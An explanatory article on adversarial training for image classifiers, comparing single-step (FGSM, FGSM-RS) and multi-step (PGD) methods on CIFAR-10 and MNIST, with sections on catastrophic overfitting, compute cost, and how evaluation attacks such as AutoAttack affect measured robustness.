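# When single-step adversarial training matches multi-step training

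## Training against one-step and multi-step attacks

An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but a classifier gets it wrong. In adversarial training, the standard defense, an algorithm perturbs each batch of images, and the network then trains on the perturbed images with their correct labels. The algorithm computes the perturbations from the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction to change each pixel to increase the network's error. It can compute that gradient once and take one large step, or take several smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each.

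Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a one-step attack as a fast way to generate adversarial examples and trained networks on the results. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, moved to several steps after finding that one-step training at larger perturbation sizes gave no robustness against multi-step attacks. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better than Free*, reported that training with a single step from a random starting point makes networks as robust as multi-step training does. Researchers still disagree about when the two methods give equal robustness.

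### The min-max problem

Let x be an image, y its label, θ the network's weights and ℓ the loss, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. Ordinary training picks θ to make the average loss small. Mądry and colleagues put a maximization inside that average:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big(\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \ell(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\Big)$$

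In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the allowed perturbation δ that most increases the current network's loss on a single image. In the outer minimization, the trainer changes the weights to lower the average of these worst-case losses.

The constraint under the inner maximum is the perturbation budget. The L-infinity norm of δ is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a budget of ε lets an attacker change every value at once by up to ε. The usual example is ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the small benchmark used in most of this research. Its images are 32 by 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, and each value is stored as a whole number from 0 to 255. An attacker can therefore raise or lower each of the 3,072 values by up to 8 levels. The allowed perturbed images fill a box centered on the original image.

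Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, point out that solving the inner problem exactly for each image is NP-hard. Training therefore relies on approximations, and their quality also matters for the outer problem. Mądry and colleagues justify the weight update with Danskin's theorem, by which the gradient of the loss at the inner maximizer gives a descent direction for the worst-case loss. In their experiments the adversarial loss fell steadily, even though the theorem's assumptions do not strictly hold for real networks, because the loss has kinks and attacks find only approximate maximizers. If the attack returns a perturbation far from the maximizer, the theorem does not support the update, which lowers the loss at that perturbation but may leave it just as high at a worse point in the box.

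### The three updates

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step from the original image:

$$\delta_{\text{FGSM}} = \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(x, y; \theta)\big)$$

It keeps only the sign of each component of the gradient. A pixel value goes up by the full ε where the gradient is positive and down by the full ε where it is negative, however small the gradient may be, so the perturbation lands on a corner of the box. (Here and below, implementations also clip the perturbed image to the valid pixel range.)

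Wong and colleagues start from a random point instead. Their method, FGSM-RS, draws η uniformly from the box, computes the gradient there, steps by α, and clips:

$$\eta \sim \mathcal{U}(-\varepsilon, \varepsilon)^d, \qquad \delta_{\text{FGSM-RS}} = \text{clip}_{\varepsilon}\big(\eta + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x\, \ell(x+\eta, y; \theta))\big)$$

Clipping sets any component above ε to ε and any component below −ε to −ε. Wong and colleagues recommend a step size of α = 1.25ε, or 10 levels when ε is 8. For a pixel value with a positive gradient, a start at −6 ends at +4, which is within the limits, while a start at +3 reaches +13 and is clipped to +8. With this step size, about five in eight values end at a limit and the rest end inside it, so the perturbation is shorter than that of plain FGSM, which moves every value by 8 levels. Andriushchenko and Flammarion calculate that its average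 Euclidean length is equivalent to moving every value by about 7 levels.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step. From a starting point δ₀, either zero or random, it computes

$$\delta_{t+1} = \text{clip}_{\varepsilon}\big(\delta_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x\, \ell(x+\delta_t, y; \theta))\big)$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the FGSM step K times, with a smaller step size α. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2 pixel levels, with a budget of 8, on CIFAR-10. PGD recomputes the gradient after each step, so it can reverse the change to a pixel if the gradient changes sign, whereas FGSM moves the pixel to the edge of the budget in a single step.

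PGD isn't guaranteed to find the maximum either, but experiments support its use. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points for each of five test images. The runs ended at distinct local maxima, but for each image their final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, which is why multi-step training became the baseline for methods that need less computation.

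### When one step is exact

For some loss functions the extra steps gain nothing. Suppose the gradient g is the same everywhere in the box, so that the loss is linear there. Then

$$\ell(x+\delta) = \ell(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

and each pixel value contributes to the sum independently of the others. The most that value i can add is ε|gᵢ|, which it does at δᵢ = ε·sign(gᵢ). Making that choice for every i gives exactly the FGSM perturbation, and the loss at that point is

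$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell(x+\delta) = \ell(x) + \varepsilon \sum_i |g_i| = \ell(x) + \varepsilon\,\|g\|_1$$

The maximum gain is ε times the L1 norm of the gradient. For three pixel values with gradients 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1, a budget of 8/255 allows an increase of 0.8 × 8/255, or about 0.025. The norm grows with the number of pixels, and Goodfellow and colleagues used this to explain why imperceptible changes do so much damage. Over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the same budget allows an increase of about 96 times the average gradient magnitude.

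Their clearest demonstration used logistic regression. The loss is curved, but it is an increasing function of a linear score, so the corner of the box that maximizes the score also maximizes the loss, and FGSM remains exact. A logistic regression model trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% under FGSM at ε = 0.25, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

In a deep network the gradient generally changes across the box, so the corner FGSM chooses may not be the worst point. Andriushchenko and Flammarion use a second-order Taylor expansion to argue that the error of the linear approximation grows with the squared length of the perturbation. The one-step method therefore benefits from a small ε. It also benefits from using FGSM-RS, whose perturbations after clipping are shorter on average than those of plain FGSM. Mądry and colleagues had already observed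 that when ε is small, the loss is often linear enough for FGSM to find a point close to the one PGD finds.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure how nearly linear the loss is by computing the cosine between the gradient at the image and the gradient at a random point in its box, averaged over images. They call this gradient alignment. It equals 1 when the loss is linear inside the box and is close to 0 when the gradients are nearly orthogonal. Alignment can change as the network trains, so an attack that solves the inner problem well in the first epoch, or pass through the training set, may solve it badly in the twentieth.

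### Counting the cost

A forward pass runs a batch through the network to compute the loss, and a backward pass propagates derivatives back to compute a gradient. Ordinary training needs one forward-backward pair per batch. FGSM training needs two, one to compute the perturbation and one to update the weights, and the random start in FGSM-RS adds none. Training with a K-step attack needs K + 1. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the same count. *Dynamic Efficient Adversarial Training Guided by Gradient Magnitude* (2021) gives totals of 2MT backward passes for FGSM-RS and (K + 1)MT for PGD over T epochs of M batches each. Ten-step training therefore needs 11 pairs per batch, 5.5 times as many as FGSM training.

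This treats all backward passes as equal, which they are not quite. An attack step needs the gradient for the image only, and Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate its backward pass at about the cost of one forward pass. An attack step then costs about two forward passes, and an ordinary training step about three. Their figures narrow the gap somewhat:

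| Training | Forward-backward pairs per batch | Ratio to FGSM | Cost in forward passes | Ratio to FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.6 |
| FGSM, FGSM-RS | 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| PGD, 2 steps | 3 | 1.5 | 7 | 1.4 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 8 | 4 | 17 | 3.4 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 11 | 5.5 | 23 | 4.6 |

The total compute for a training run also depends on the number of epochs. To reach 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, Wong and colleagues needed 15 epochs of FGSM-RS but only 10 of seven-step PGD. Over the full run, each batch of the training set therefore took 30 forward-backward pairs with FGSM-RS and 80 with PGD, a ratio of 2.7 rather than the 4 in the table. The ratio of clock times can differ again. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) measured 1,996 seconds for FGSM training and 6,954 for PGD training, a ratio of about 3.5.

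### Robust accuracy and catastrophic overfitting

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under a given attack at a given budget. Clean accuracy is the share it classifies correctly without an attack. Robust accuracy should be reported with the attack used, because it varies between attacks. The wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, and at a budget of 8/255 its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. Each robust accuracy is an upper bound on the network's accuracy under the strongest possible attack at that budget, since a better attack might cause more misclassifications.

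Researchers can use far stronger attacks for evaluation than is practical for training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion, following Wong and colleagues, evaluate with PGD-50-10, which takes 50 steps of size ε/4 from each of 10 random starting points. An image counts as robust only if all ten attempts fail, so testing it can take up to 500 gradient computations. Many later papers report AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks, partly because it is less susceptible to gradient masking, where gradients no longer point to adversarial examples that exist.

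The difference between the training attack and the evaluation attack matters most when single-step training collapses. In this failure, which Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting, accuracy against multi-step attacks suddenly falls to near zero while the network still appears to resist the attack it trains on. Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded such a collapse in a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, during FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Around epoch 23, PGD accuracy dropped from 40.1% to 0.0% while FGSM accuracy jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, so an evaluation using only FGSM would have suggested that robustness had roughly doubled.

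Before the collapse, FGSM solved the inner maximization problem well, and the average loss under PGD never exceeded the loss under FGSM by more than 5%. During the collapse, gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. The linear approximation became inaccurate, and FGSM perturbations stopped being harmful.

The network had in effect adapted to the few points of the box that the training attack produces. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) tested a collapsed network with FGSM at a range of step sizes and found that accuracy was high at 6/255 but much lower at the smaller step size of 2/255. Wong and colleagues had earlier found consistent evidence by attacking a collapsed network with PGD. The successful perturbations tended to lie between the image and the edge of the box, a region that FGSM training from a zero start never samples.

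Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, counts a collapse when, on held-out validation images, PGD-10 accuracy drops by more than 30 points in one epoch and stays below 10% for the next three, while FGSM accuracy remains above 30%. In one run that Pan measured at short intervals, the collapse took 75 batches, about a fifth of an epoch.

Pan's measurements also involve weight averaging, a common addition to training. Alongside the current weights w, the program keeps a running average that it updates after every batch:

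$$\bar{w} \leftarrow 0.9995\,\bar{w} + 0.0005\,w$$

With this decay rate, the average reflects roughly the last 2,000 batches, or about five epochs in Pan's setup. Evaluation then uses the averaged network instead of the latest one, which can affect whether a run appears to fail. In one FGSM run, the latest network's PGD-10 accuracy fell from 44% to 11% within 100 batches, while the averaged network stayed at 44–46% throughout, after Pan recomputed its normalization statistics.

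### What parity means

Single-step training reaches parity with multi-step training if their robust accuracies differ by no more than a margin stated in advance, at the same budget and under the same strong attack. Papers in this field often describe one method as "matching" another without specifying all of these conditions.

Pan and Yao trained more than twenty methods in one codebase. Their most robust multi-step entry on CIFAR-10, PGD training with weight averaging, scored 50.49% under AutoAttack. LIET, a single-step method from 2025 that removes label information during training, scored 49.99%. Both figures are means of three runs with a standard deviation of 0.15. The half-point gap is about four standard errors wide, so it is probably real, though three runs are few. The two methods match if the margin is one point but not if it is a quarter of a point, so choosing the margin after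 seeing the scores can determine the answer. Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training, but they set no margin for a match.

The ranking of the same two methods reverses under PGD with 50 steps: LIET, the single-step method, scored 55.97%, and weight-averaged PGD training scored 54.17%. Anyone claiming parity from PGD results alone would therefore have missed LIET's deficit under AutoAttack.

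A claim that single-step adversarial training matches multi-step training needs to specify the perturbation budget ε. At ε = 0, both methods reduce to ordinary training, so they match trivially. As ε grows, the gradient can change more within the range of allowed perturbations, and one step becomes a worse substitute for many. A match at ε = 2/255 is therefore weak evidence for a match at 8/255.

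Parity here refers only to robust accuracy. In Pan and Yao's CIFAR-10 runs, clean accuracy was 80.68% for LIET and 82.36% for weight-averaged PGD training, a larger gap than under AutoAttack.

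## Three views on whether one gradient step is enough

Some researchers argue that one step is enough if the method avoids a few known mistakes. Others argue that more steps still add robustness. A middle position is that two steps give most of the benefit with little extra computation.

The experiments behind these positions date mostly from 2020 to 2022, and their scores are out of date. In the best-known comparison from 2020, ten-step training reached about 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. In Pan and Yao's 2026 runs, the best single-step and multi-step methods score 54–56% under PGD with 50 steps. Designers of new methods still use the arguments for these positions.

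### One step is enough if the attack is set up well

Wong and colleagues wanted to explain why "free" adversarial training, a 2019 method, produced networks that resisted PGD when FGSM training did not. Both methods move the perturbation by one full-size step at a time. Free training repeats each batch several times, and on each repeat a single backward pass updates both the weights and the perturbation. It then starts the next batch from the perturbation left over from the previous one. A perturbation computed for one set of images has no particular reason to harm another set, so Wong and colleagues guessed that its content was irrelevant and that the benefit came from starting anywhere other than zero.

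To test this, they changed FGSM training one piece at a time. Every run below trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 for 30 epochs. Each figure is a mean over three random seeds. They evaluated the networks with the PGD-50-10 attack.

| Starting point | Step size | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Perturbation left from the previous batch | 8/255 | 86.02% | 42.37% |
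| Random | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

The leftover perturbation works nearly as well as fresh noise, which fits the guess. The setting in the last row fails because a step of 16 levels moves every pixel value to the edge of the box or past it, wherever in the box it starts, and clipping then puts it on the edge. The random start therefore affects only where the algorithm computes the gradient, and the final perturbation is a corner of the box, as in plain FGSM. In a finer sweep, robust accuracy rose as the step size increased to 10 levels and fell to zero above 11. Both failed settings classify unperturbed images about as well as the others, so clean accuracy doesn't reveal the failure.

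Tramèr and colleagues tried random starts in 2017, but with a narrower choice of starting points. They first changed each pixel by plus or minus half the budget ε and then by another half, so the total change could only be 0 or ±ε. In 2020, Wong and colleagues ran this version on MNIST, a benchmark of small handwritten-digit images, with ε = 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Its robust accuracy over ten seeds averaged 34.58% with a standard deviation of 36 points, so the outcome depended largely on the seed. Drawing each pixel's starting change uniformly from the whole range between −ε and ε raised the average to 72.92%. Also increasing the step to full size raised it to 86.21% and cut the standard deviation to 0.75 points.

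Wong and colleagues concluded that training perturbations should span the whole box, because a network trained only on changes of 0 and ±ε can become robust to those values but not to others. They also argued that a rough solution of the inner maximization is enough for training, although evaluation still needs many steps and restarts. This second argument is the core of the case for single-step training. The difference between training and evaluation is plausible, because the reported accuracy is wrong if an evaluation attack misses a harmful perturbation, whereas training can attack the same image again in the next epoch, after the network has changed.

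The parity claim rested on a comparison with published numbers. FGSM-RS reached 46.06%, against 45.80% for the seven-step training of Mądry and colleagues and 46.33% for free training. Wong and colleagues noted that both older figures came from different networks and weaker attacks, which if anything made the older methods look better. But in the same table, seven-step PGD reached 50.69% under their own faster recipe, which is hard to reconcile with the words "as effective".

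On MNIST, Wong and colleagues tested robustness with exact verification. They trained two small convolutional networks at ε = 0.3, one with FGSM-RS and one with 40-step PGD, and used mixed-integer linear programming to determine, for each image, whether any perturbation within a given budget could change the prediction. FGSM is a weak attack, so networks trained with it might merely hide their adversarial examples from gradient attacks. Such gradient masking cannot inflate the verification result, which does not depend on gradients.

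| Training | PGD attack, ε = 0.1 | Exact verification, ε = 0.1 | PGD attack, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40-step PGD | 97.66% | 96.7% | 89.90% |
| FGSM-RS | 97.53% | 96.8% | 88.77% |

At ε = 0.1 the two networks have practically equal verified robustness. This is the most reliable single piece of evidence for parity, because no stronger attack can overturn it. But 0.1 is only a third of the training budget, and at the full 0.3 the verification problem was too large to solve in reasonable time. The only comparison at 0.3 uses the PGD attack, under which multi-step training is 1.1 points ahead. The same computational limit rules out verifying networks for CIFAR-10, the dataset that most of the debate is about.

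Later supporters of single-step training mostly concede that the random start alone is unreliable. In the longer runs of *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), the random start delayed catastrophic overfitting from about epoch 20 to about epoch 70 but did not prevent it. Newer methods therefore change how the single step begins or add a penalty to the loss. *Make Some Noise* (2022) introduced N-FGSM, which adds noise wider than the perturbation budget before the gradient step and does not clip the result afterwards. N-FGSM matched or beat the robust accuracy of GradAlign, a single-step method described below, with about a third of the computation.

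Pan and Yao hold this view today for methods that start the perturbation in a principled way and use some regularization. Teymourian and colleagues also present SORA as a reliable single-step method. The claim has changed somewhat since 2020, when it was that a random start and a well-chosen step size were enough.

### More steps still add robustness

Andriushchenko and Flammarion adopted the network and fast training schedule of Wong and colleagues and trained the competing methods side by side. Their comparison includes GradAlign, their own remedy for catastrophic overfitting. GradAlign trains on FGSM perturbations but adds a penalty to the loss:

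$$\lambda\,\Big(1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x \ell(x, y; \theta),\; \nabla_x \ell(x+\eta, y; \theta)\big)\Big)$$

Here η is a random point in the box, and λ is the weight of the penalty, which is 0.2 at a budget of 8/255. The cosine is the gradient alignment, so minimizing the penalty pushes the network toward a loss that is nearly linear inside the box. Training takes about three times as long as with FGSM because minimizing the penalty requires differentiating through the gradients.

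The CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 are means over five seeds, each followed by its standard deviation. The table gives compute in forward-backward pairs per batch, with GradAlign's figure converted from its running time.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-50-10) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.16% | 0.02 ± 0.04% | 2 |
| FGSM-RS | 84.32% | 45.10 ± 0.56% | 2 |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 81.00% | 47.58 ± 0.24% | about 6 |
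| PGD-2 | 82.15% | 48.43 ± 0.40% | 3 |
| PGD-10 | 81.88% | 50.04 ± 0.79% | 11 |

Excluding GradAlign, robust accuracy rises with the number of steps. Ten-step training beats FGSM-RS by 4.9 points, far more than the variation between seeds can explain. It beats GradAlign by 2.5 points.

Smaller differences in the table are less reliable. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured robust accuracy on 1,000 test images, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points from the choice of images alone. The error in the difference between two methods is smaller if they tested both on the same images, but the 0.85-point difference between PGD-2 and GradAlign is still weak evidence that one is better.

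A table of this sort doesn't show why more steps help. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested the variety explanation. If FGSM training fails because its perturbations always lie on corners of the box, then PGD training should also fail when its perturbations lie only on corners. They ran the usual ten-step attack during training, then moved each pixel's perturbation to +ε or −ε, so the network never saw a perturbation from the interior of the box. It reached 50.64 ± 0.23%, against 50.48 ± 0.20% for ordinary ten-step training in the same experiment, while FGSM training collapsed to 0.00%.

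FGSM and the modified PGD both train only on corners, but FGSM picks the corner from one gradient, while PGD picks it after several corrections. Andriushchenko and Flammarion conclude that the key is an iterative procedure that finds a corner with sufficiently high loss, and that variety is not crucial.

The test does refute the claim that training perturbations *need* to span the box. It leaves open whether interior points help an attack that has only one step to spend, and the ablation of Wong and colleagues suggests that a random start does help such an attack somehow. Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute that help to the shorter perturbations of FGSM-RS. They prove that the average length per pixel value is at most

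$$\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} - \frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}}$$

for a step of size α, and the bound is nearly exact for images with many pixels.

This formula matches the pattern in the ablation by Wong and colleagues. With ε at 8 levels, it gives a length of 6.5 levels for a step of 8 and 7.1 for a step of 10. A step of 16 gives exactly 8, the same as plain FGSM, and those are the two settings that scored 0.00%.

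If length is what matters, a random start should be unnecessary. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with FGSM, using no random start and a step of 7 levels instead of 8, and stopped each run before any collapse. Robust accuracy was 45.35%, compared with 45.60% for FGSM-RS and 36.35% for FGSM with the full step.

Those who favor more steps think the main weakness of single-step training is that it stays stable by training on weaker perturbations than the budget allows, which leaves it less robust than PGD training. Perturbation length can't be the whole explanation for this stability, though, because N-FGSM does not collapse even though its wider noise and lack of clipping would each tend to make the perturbation longer.

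GradAlign's remaining 2.5-point deficit also has two possible explanations. It might come from taking one step instead of ten, or from the penalty, which constrains what the network can learn. It does not come from catastrophic overfitting, because the penalty prevented collapse even in runs of 200 epochs. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also trained two-step PGD with the GradAlign penalty, and it scored 47.76%, slightly below the 48.43% of two-step PGD without it. The difference is within the noise, but it hints that the penalty may slightly reduce robustness when there is no risk of collapse.

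Li, Jana and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, disputed the parity claim on different grounds. Wong and colleagues had compared their method with the original PGD result, but PGD training had improved since that result through a better learning-rate schedule and early stopping. With those two changes, it reached 51.74% on an 18-layer network, compared with 46.14% for FGSM-RS.

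Part of that 5.6-point gap comes from training length, not the number of steps. The PGD schedule was set for 100 epochs and the FGSM-RS runs lasted 30, because FGSM-RS tended to collapse in longer training. To separate the two causes, Li and colleagues modified FGSM-RS so that it could train on the long schedule. Their program checks robust accuracy on held-out images every 20 batches, and if accuracy has dropped by more than ten points, it switches to ten-step PGD until the network recovers. This version scored 48.43%, so by their figures the longer schedule accounts for about 2.3 points of the gap, and about 3.3 points remain.

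When Li and colleagues measured robust accuracy every ten batches in a successful FGSM-RS run, they saw it fall suddenly near the end of training and recover within a few batches, which evaluation once per epoch had missed. They inferred that the random start does not prevent catastrophic overfitting but makes recovery from it likely. To test this, they replaced the random start with short bursts of PGD for recovery, and the network stayed robust through several collapses. A small amount of well-timed multi-step training can therefore serve the purpose that Wong and colleagues had attributed to noise.

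A result in the same paper complicates the case for using many steps throughout training. Li and colleagues trained with the repaired single-step method for 70 epochs, then with PGD for fewer than ten. This hybrid reached 53.09% robust accuracy, higher than PGD training from start to finish, and took 41 minutes instead of 166. Its single-step phase used a budget of only 4/255. With the same change of budget, full PGD training improved to 52.14%, about one point below the hybrid.

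Their explanation is that a network early in training is so easy to fool that weak and strong attacks have much the same effect, and that stronger attacks become useful only once the network has some resistance. If so, more steps do add robustness, but most of the steps in ordinary PGD training are wasted.

### Two steps are the better bargain

The argument for two steps starts from the same 2020 table. Ten-step PGD uses nine more forward-backward pairs per batch than FGSM-RS and gains 4.9 points. The first extra pair, which adds the second gradient step, accounts for 3.3 of those points, and the other eight add 1.6 in total. GradAlign gains 2.5 points over FGSM-RS with about four extra pairs. At this budget, two-step training therefore takes less computation than GradAlign and is more robust by a small and uncertain margin.

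A NeurIPS 2020 reviewer of the GradAlign paper wrote that a method three times slower than FGSM training should be compared with three-step PGD. This was a modest request, because three-step training needs four forward-backward pairs per batch, and about five steps would fit in the time GradAlign takes. Pan and Yao's timings suggest that newer hardware and code have not solved the problem, since GradAlign took 2.8 times as long as FGSM in their CIFAR-10 runs.

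Two-step training only works this well with the right step size. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried three versions at 8/255:

| Starting point | Size of each step | Robust accuracy (PGD-50-10) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | ε/2 | 45.06 ± 0.44% |
| Random | ε | 48.07 ± 0.52% |
| Zero | ε/2 | 48.43 ± 0.40% |

The chosen rule takes two steps from the original image, each half the size of the budget. These steps are too short with a random start. A pixel value that starts at −6 levels and needs to increase can reach only +2, while one that starts at zero can reach the limit of +8. Using a random start without lengthening the steps cancels the gain from the second step, so this version does no better than FGSM-RS.

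That sensitivity may explain why few-step training had a poor reputation. Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite an earlier three-step baseline that reached only 32.51% accuracy under a weaker attack than theirs, and another group's two-step runs that suffered catastrophic overfitting. They suspect that the step size caused the low accuracy, and that the learning-rate schedule and a different update rule inside the attack caused the overfitting.

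The preferred version takes two steps of 4 levels from zero, so each pixel value changes first by +4 or −4 and ends with a total change of +8, 0 or −8. Wong and colleagues blamed these same values for the failure of the 2017 random start, yet two-step training on them is robust. The two methods differ in how a change comes to be 0. In the 2017 method, this depends on whether the random start happened to oppose the gradient. In two-step PGD, the change reaches the full 8 levels if the gradient keeps its sign after the first step, and returns to 0 only if the sign flips, which shows that the linear approximation was wrong there. This supports the corner test's conclusion that the choice of perturbation matters more than its variety.

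*Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* describes two-step PGD as a single-step method with a good starting point. The first step only finds a start that is already adversarial, and the second is an FGSM step from there. The paper nevertheless favors a single step. If the additional gradient only provides a good start, a program might get one without that gradient by reusing information from earlier in training, which the paper's methods try to do. The two positions therefore differ partly over whether to compute the first gradient afresh or reuse an old one.

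If N-FGSM matches GradAlign's robust accuracy with the same computation as plain FGSM, then on the 2020 figures its robust accuracy would be about one point below that of two-step training, and it would use a third fewer forward-backward pairs. Experiments can't decide whether one point of robust accuracy is worth 50% more computation, because that depends on what the network is for.

Two-step training can also collapse. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, it was stable at 8/255, but some runs failed at 16/255. These results are also old for this field. Pan and Yao's benchmark of more than twenty methods does not include two-step PGD, so it does not show how a well-tuned version would compare with the single-step methods of the last few years.

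### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement concerns how to run the comparison, including which attack to use for evaluation. The 2020 figures above all come from PGD, and the gap between two-step and ten-step training is 1.6 points. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, a larger swing between PGD and AutoAttack reversed the order of LIET and weight-averaged PGD training. Differences as small as those between these positions can therefore depend on the attack.

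The training recipe matters at least as much as the number of gradient steps. Wong and colleagues found that their networks matched older results, but those results came from a different network and training schedule. Li and colleagues found a large gap between PGD and FGSM-RS after training PGD on a longer schedule. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the number of gradient steps.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion found all their methods nearly equal on CIFAR-10 at perturbation budgets up to 6/255, so the dispute is about 8/255 and above. The answer also depends on the dataset. At 8/255, GradAlign trailed two-step PGD by 5.2 points on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, while the difference on CIFAR-10 was under one point.

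Researchers also differ in how they weigh reliability. If a method works in four runs out of five and its robust accuracy collapses to zero in the fifth, the mean describes none of the runs. A researcher who can detect the collapse and restart will care about the four good runs and the compute lost on the fifth. Someone who can train a large network only once will care about the chance of failure, and may prefer multi-step training even if successful single-step runs are just as robust.

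## How the choice of evaluation attack changes the result

Any attack overstates robust accuracy by an unknown amount. This amount varies between networks, so a weak attack can rank training methods incorrectly. Ordinary PGD tends to miss more adversarial examples on networks from single-step training. In several cases where single-step training appeared to beat multi-step training, the advantage disappears under a stronger attack.

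### How gradient attacks fail

PGD works only if the gradient of the loss points toward a misclassification. Under gradient masking, the gradient no longer points that way, although adversarial examples still exist. The simplest cause of gradient masking is rounding.

A classifier's last layer outputs one number per class, called a logit and written z. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities p, and the cross-entropy loss is −log p for the correct class y. Its gradient with respect to the image is

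$$\nabla_x \text{CE} = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\big(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\big)$$

As the network grows more confident, every p_i in this sum shrinks toward zero. With two classes, the expression has a single coefficient, 1/(1 + eᵐ), where m is the logit margin (the correct logit minus the wrong one).

| Logit margin m | Coefficient on the gradient |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 20 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
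| 100 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 200 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸⁷ |

PGD uses only the sign of each gradient component, so a tiny gradient would do no harm in exact arithmetic. But single-precision arithmetic cannot store a positive number below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so at a margin of 200 the gradient rounds to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD leaves the image where it started and the evaluation counts it as robust. In half precision this happens at a margin of about 17. Andriushchenko and Flammarion train in half precision but evaluate in single precision, because low-precision gradients can make a model look more robust than it is.

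A network with a large logit margin can still be easy to fool. Multiplying all the logits by 100 turns a margin of 2 into 200 without changing the prediction on any image, perturbed or not. True robustness therefore stays the same, but robust accuracy under PGD can rise almost to clean accuracy.

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tested a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues had published in 2019. With the original logits, nearly every component of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant made PGD much more effective. On the full test set, the network had a clean accuracy of 81.30%. An attack on the cross-entropy loss lowered accuracy only to 79.67%, while a combination of attacks lowered it to 40.22%.

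Masking can also occur when the gradient is not zero. After catastrophic overfitting, gradients at nearby points of the box are almost orthogonal, so a large step along one of them may not help the attack. Pan connects this to logit margins, which training can enlarge without changing any prediction on clean images. Larger margins flatten the loss around those images, so attacks with few steps stall there, but longer attacks still reach the decision boundary. Some defenses make the network's output discontinuous, and the gradient does not reflect the jumps.

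### The four parts of AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to run without tuning, because badly tuned attacks were a common reason for inflated scores. It combines four attacks with fixed settings.

The first is Auto-PGD (APGD) on the cross-entropy loss, which guards against a poor step size. Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size, and its loss usually stops improving after a few iterations, so running it for longer adds little. APGD starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set points (iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 in a 100-iteration run). It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if neither the step size nor the best loss has changed since the last check. After halving, it resumes from the best point so far. It also uses momentum, which carries part of each move into the next.

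APGD on cross-entropy still fails when the softmax saturates. The second attack therefore runs APGD on a different loss, the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR):

$$\text{DLR}(x,y) = \frac{z_w - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here w is the wrong class with the largest logit, and the subscripts in parentheses rank all the logits from largest to smallest. If the correct class has a logit of 10 and the next two have 8 and 5, the loss is (8 − 10)/(10 − 5) = −0.4. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves the loss at −0.4, so scaling up a network's outputs does not make its adversarial examples harder to find. The loss is positive only when the network misclassifies the image.

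AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which tries to turn the image into one particular wrong class t:

$$\text{DLR}_t(x,y) = \frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)}\big)}$$

The denominator has to change because t may be the class in third place. The old denominator would then equal the numerator with its sign reversed, so the loss would stay at −1 whatever the attack did. APGD runs once for each of nine target classes, which on CIFAR-10 are all the wrong ones. This keeps the attack from being limited to one wrong class when another would have been easier to reach.

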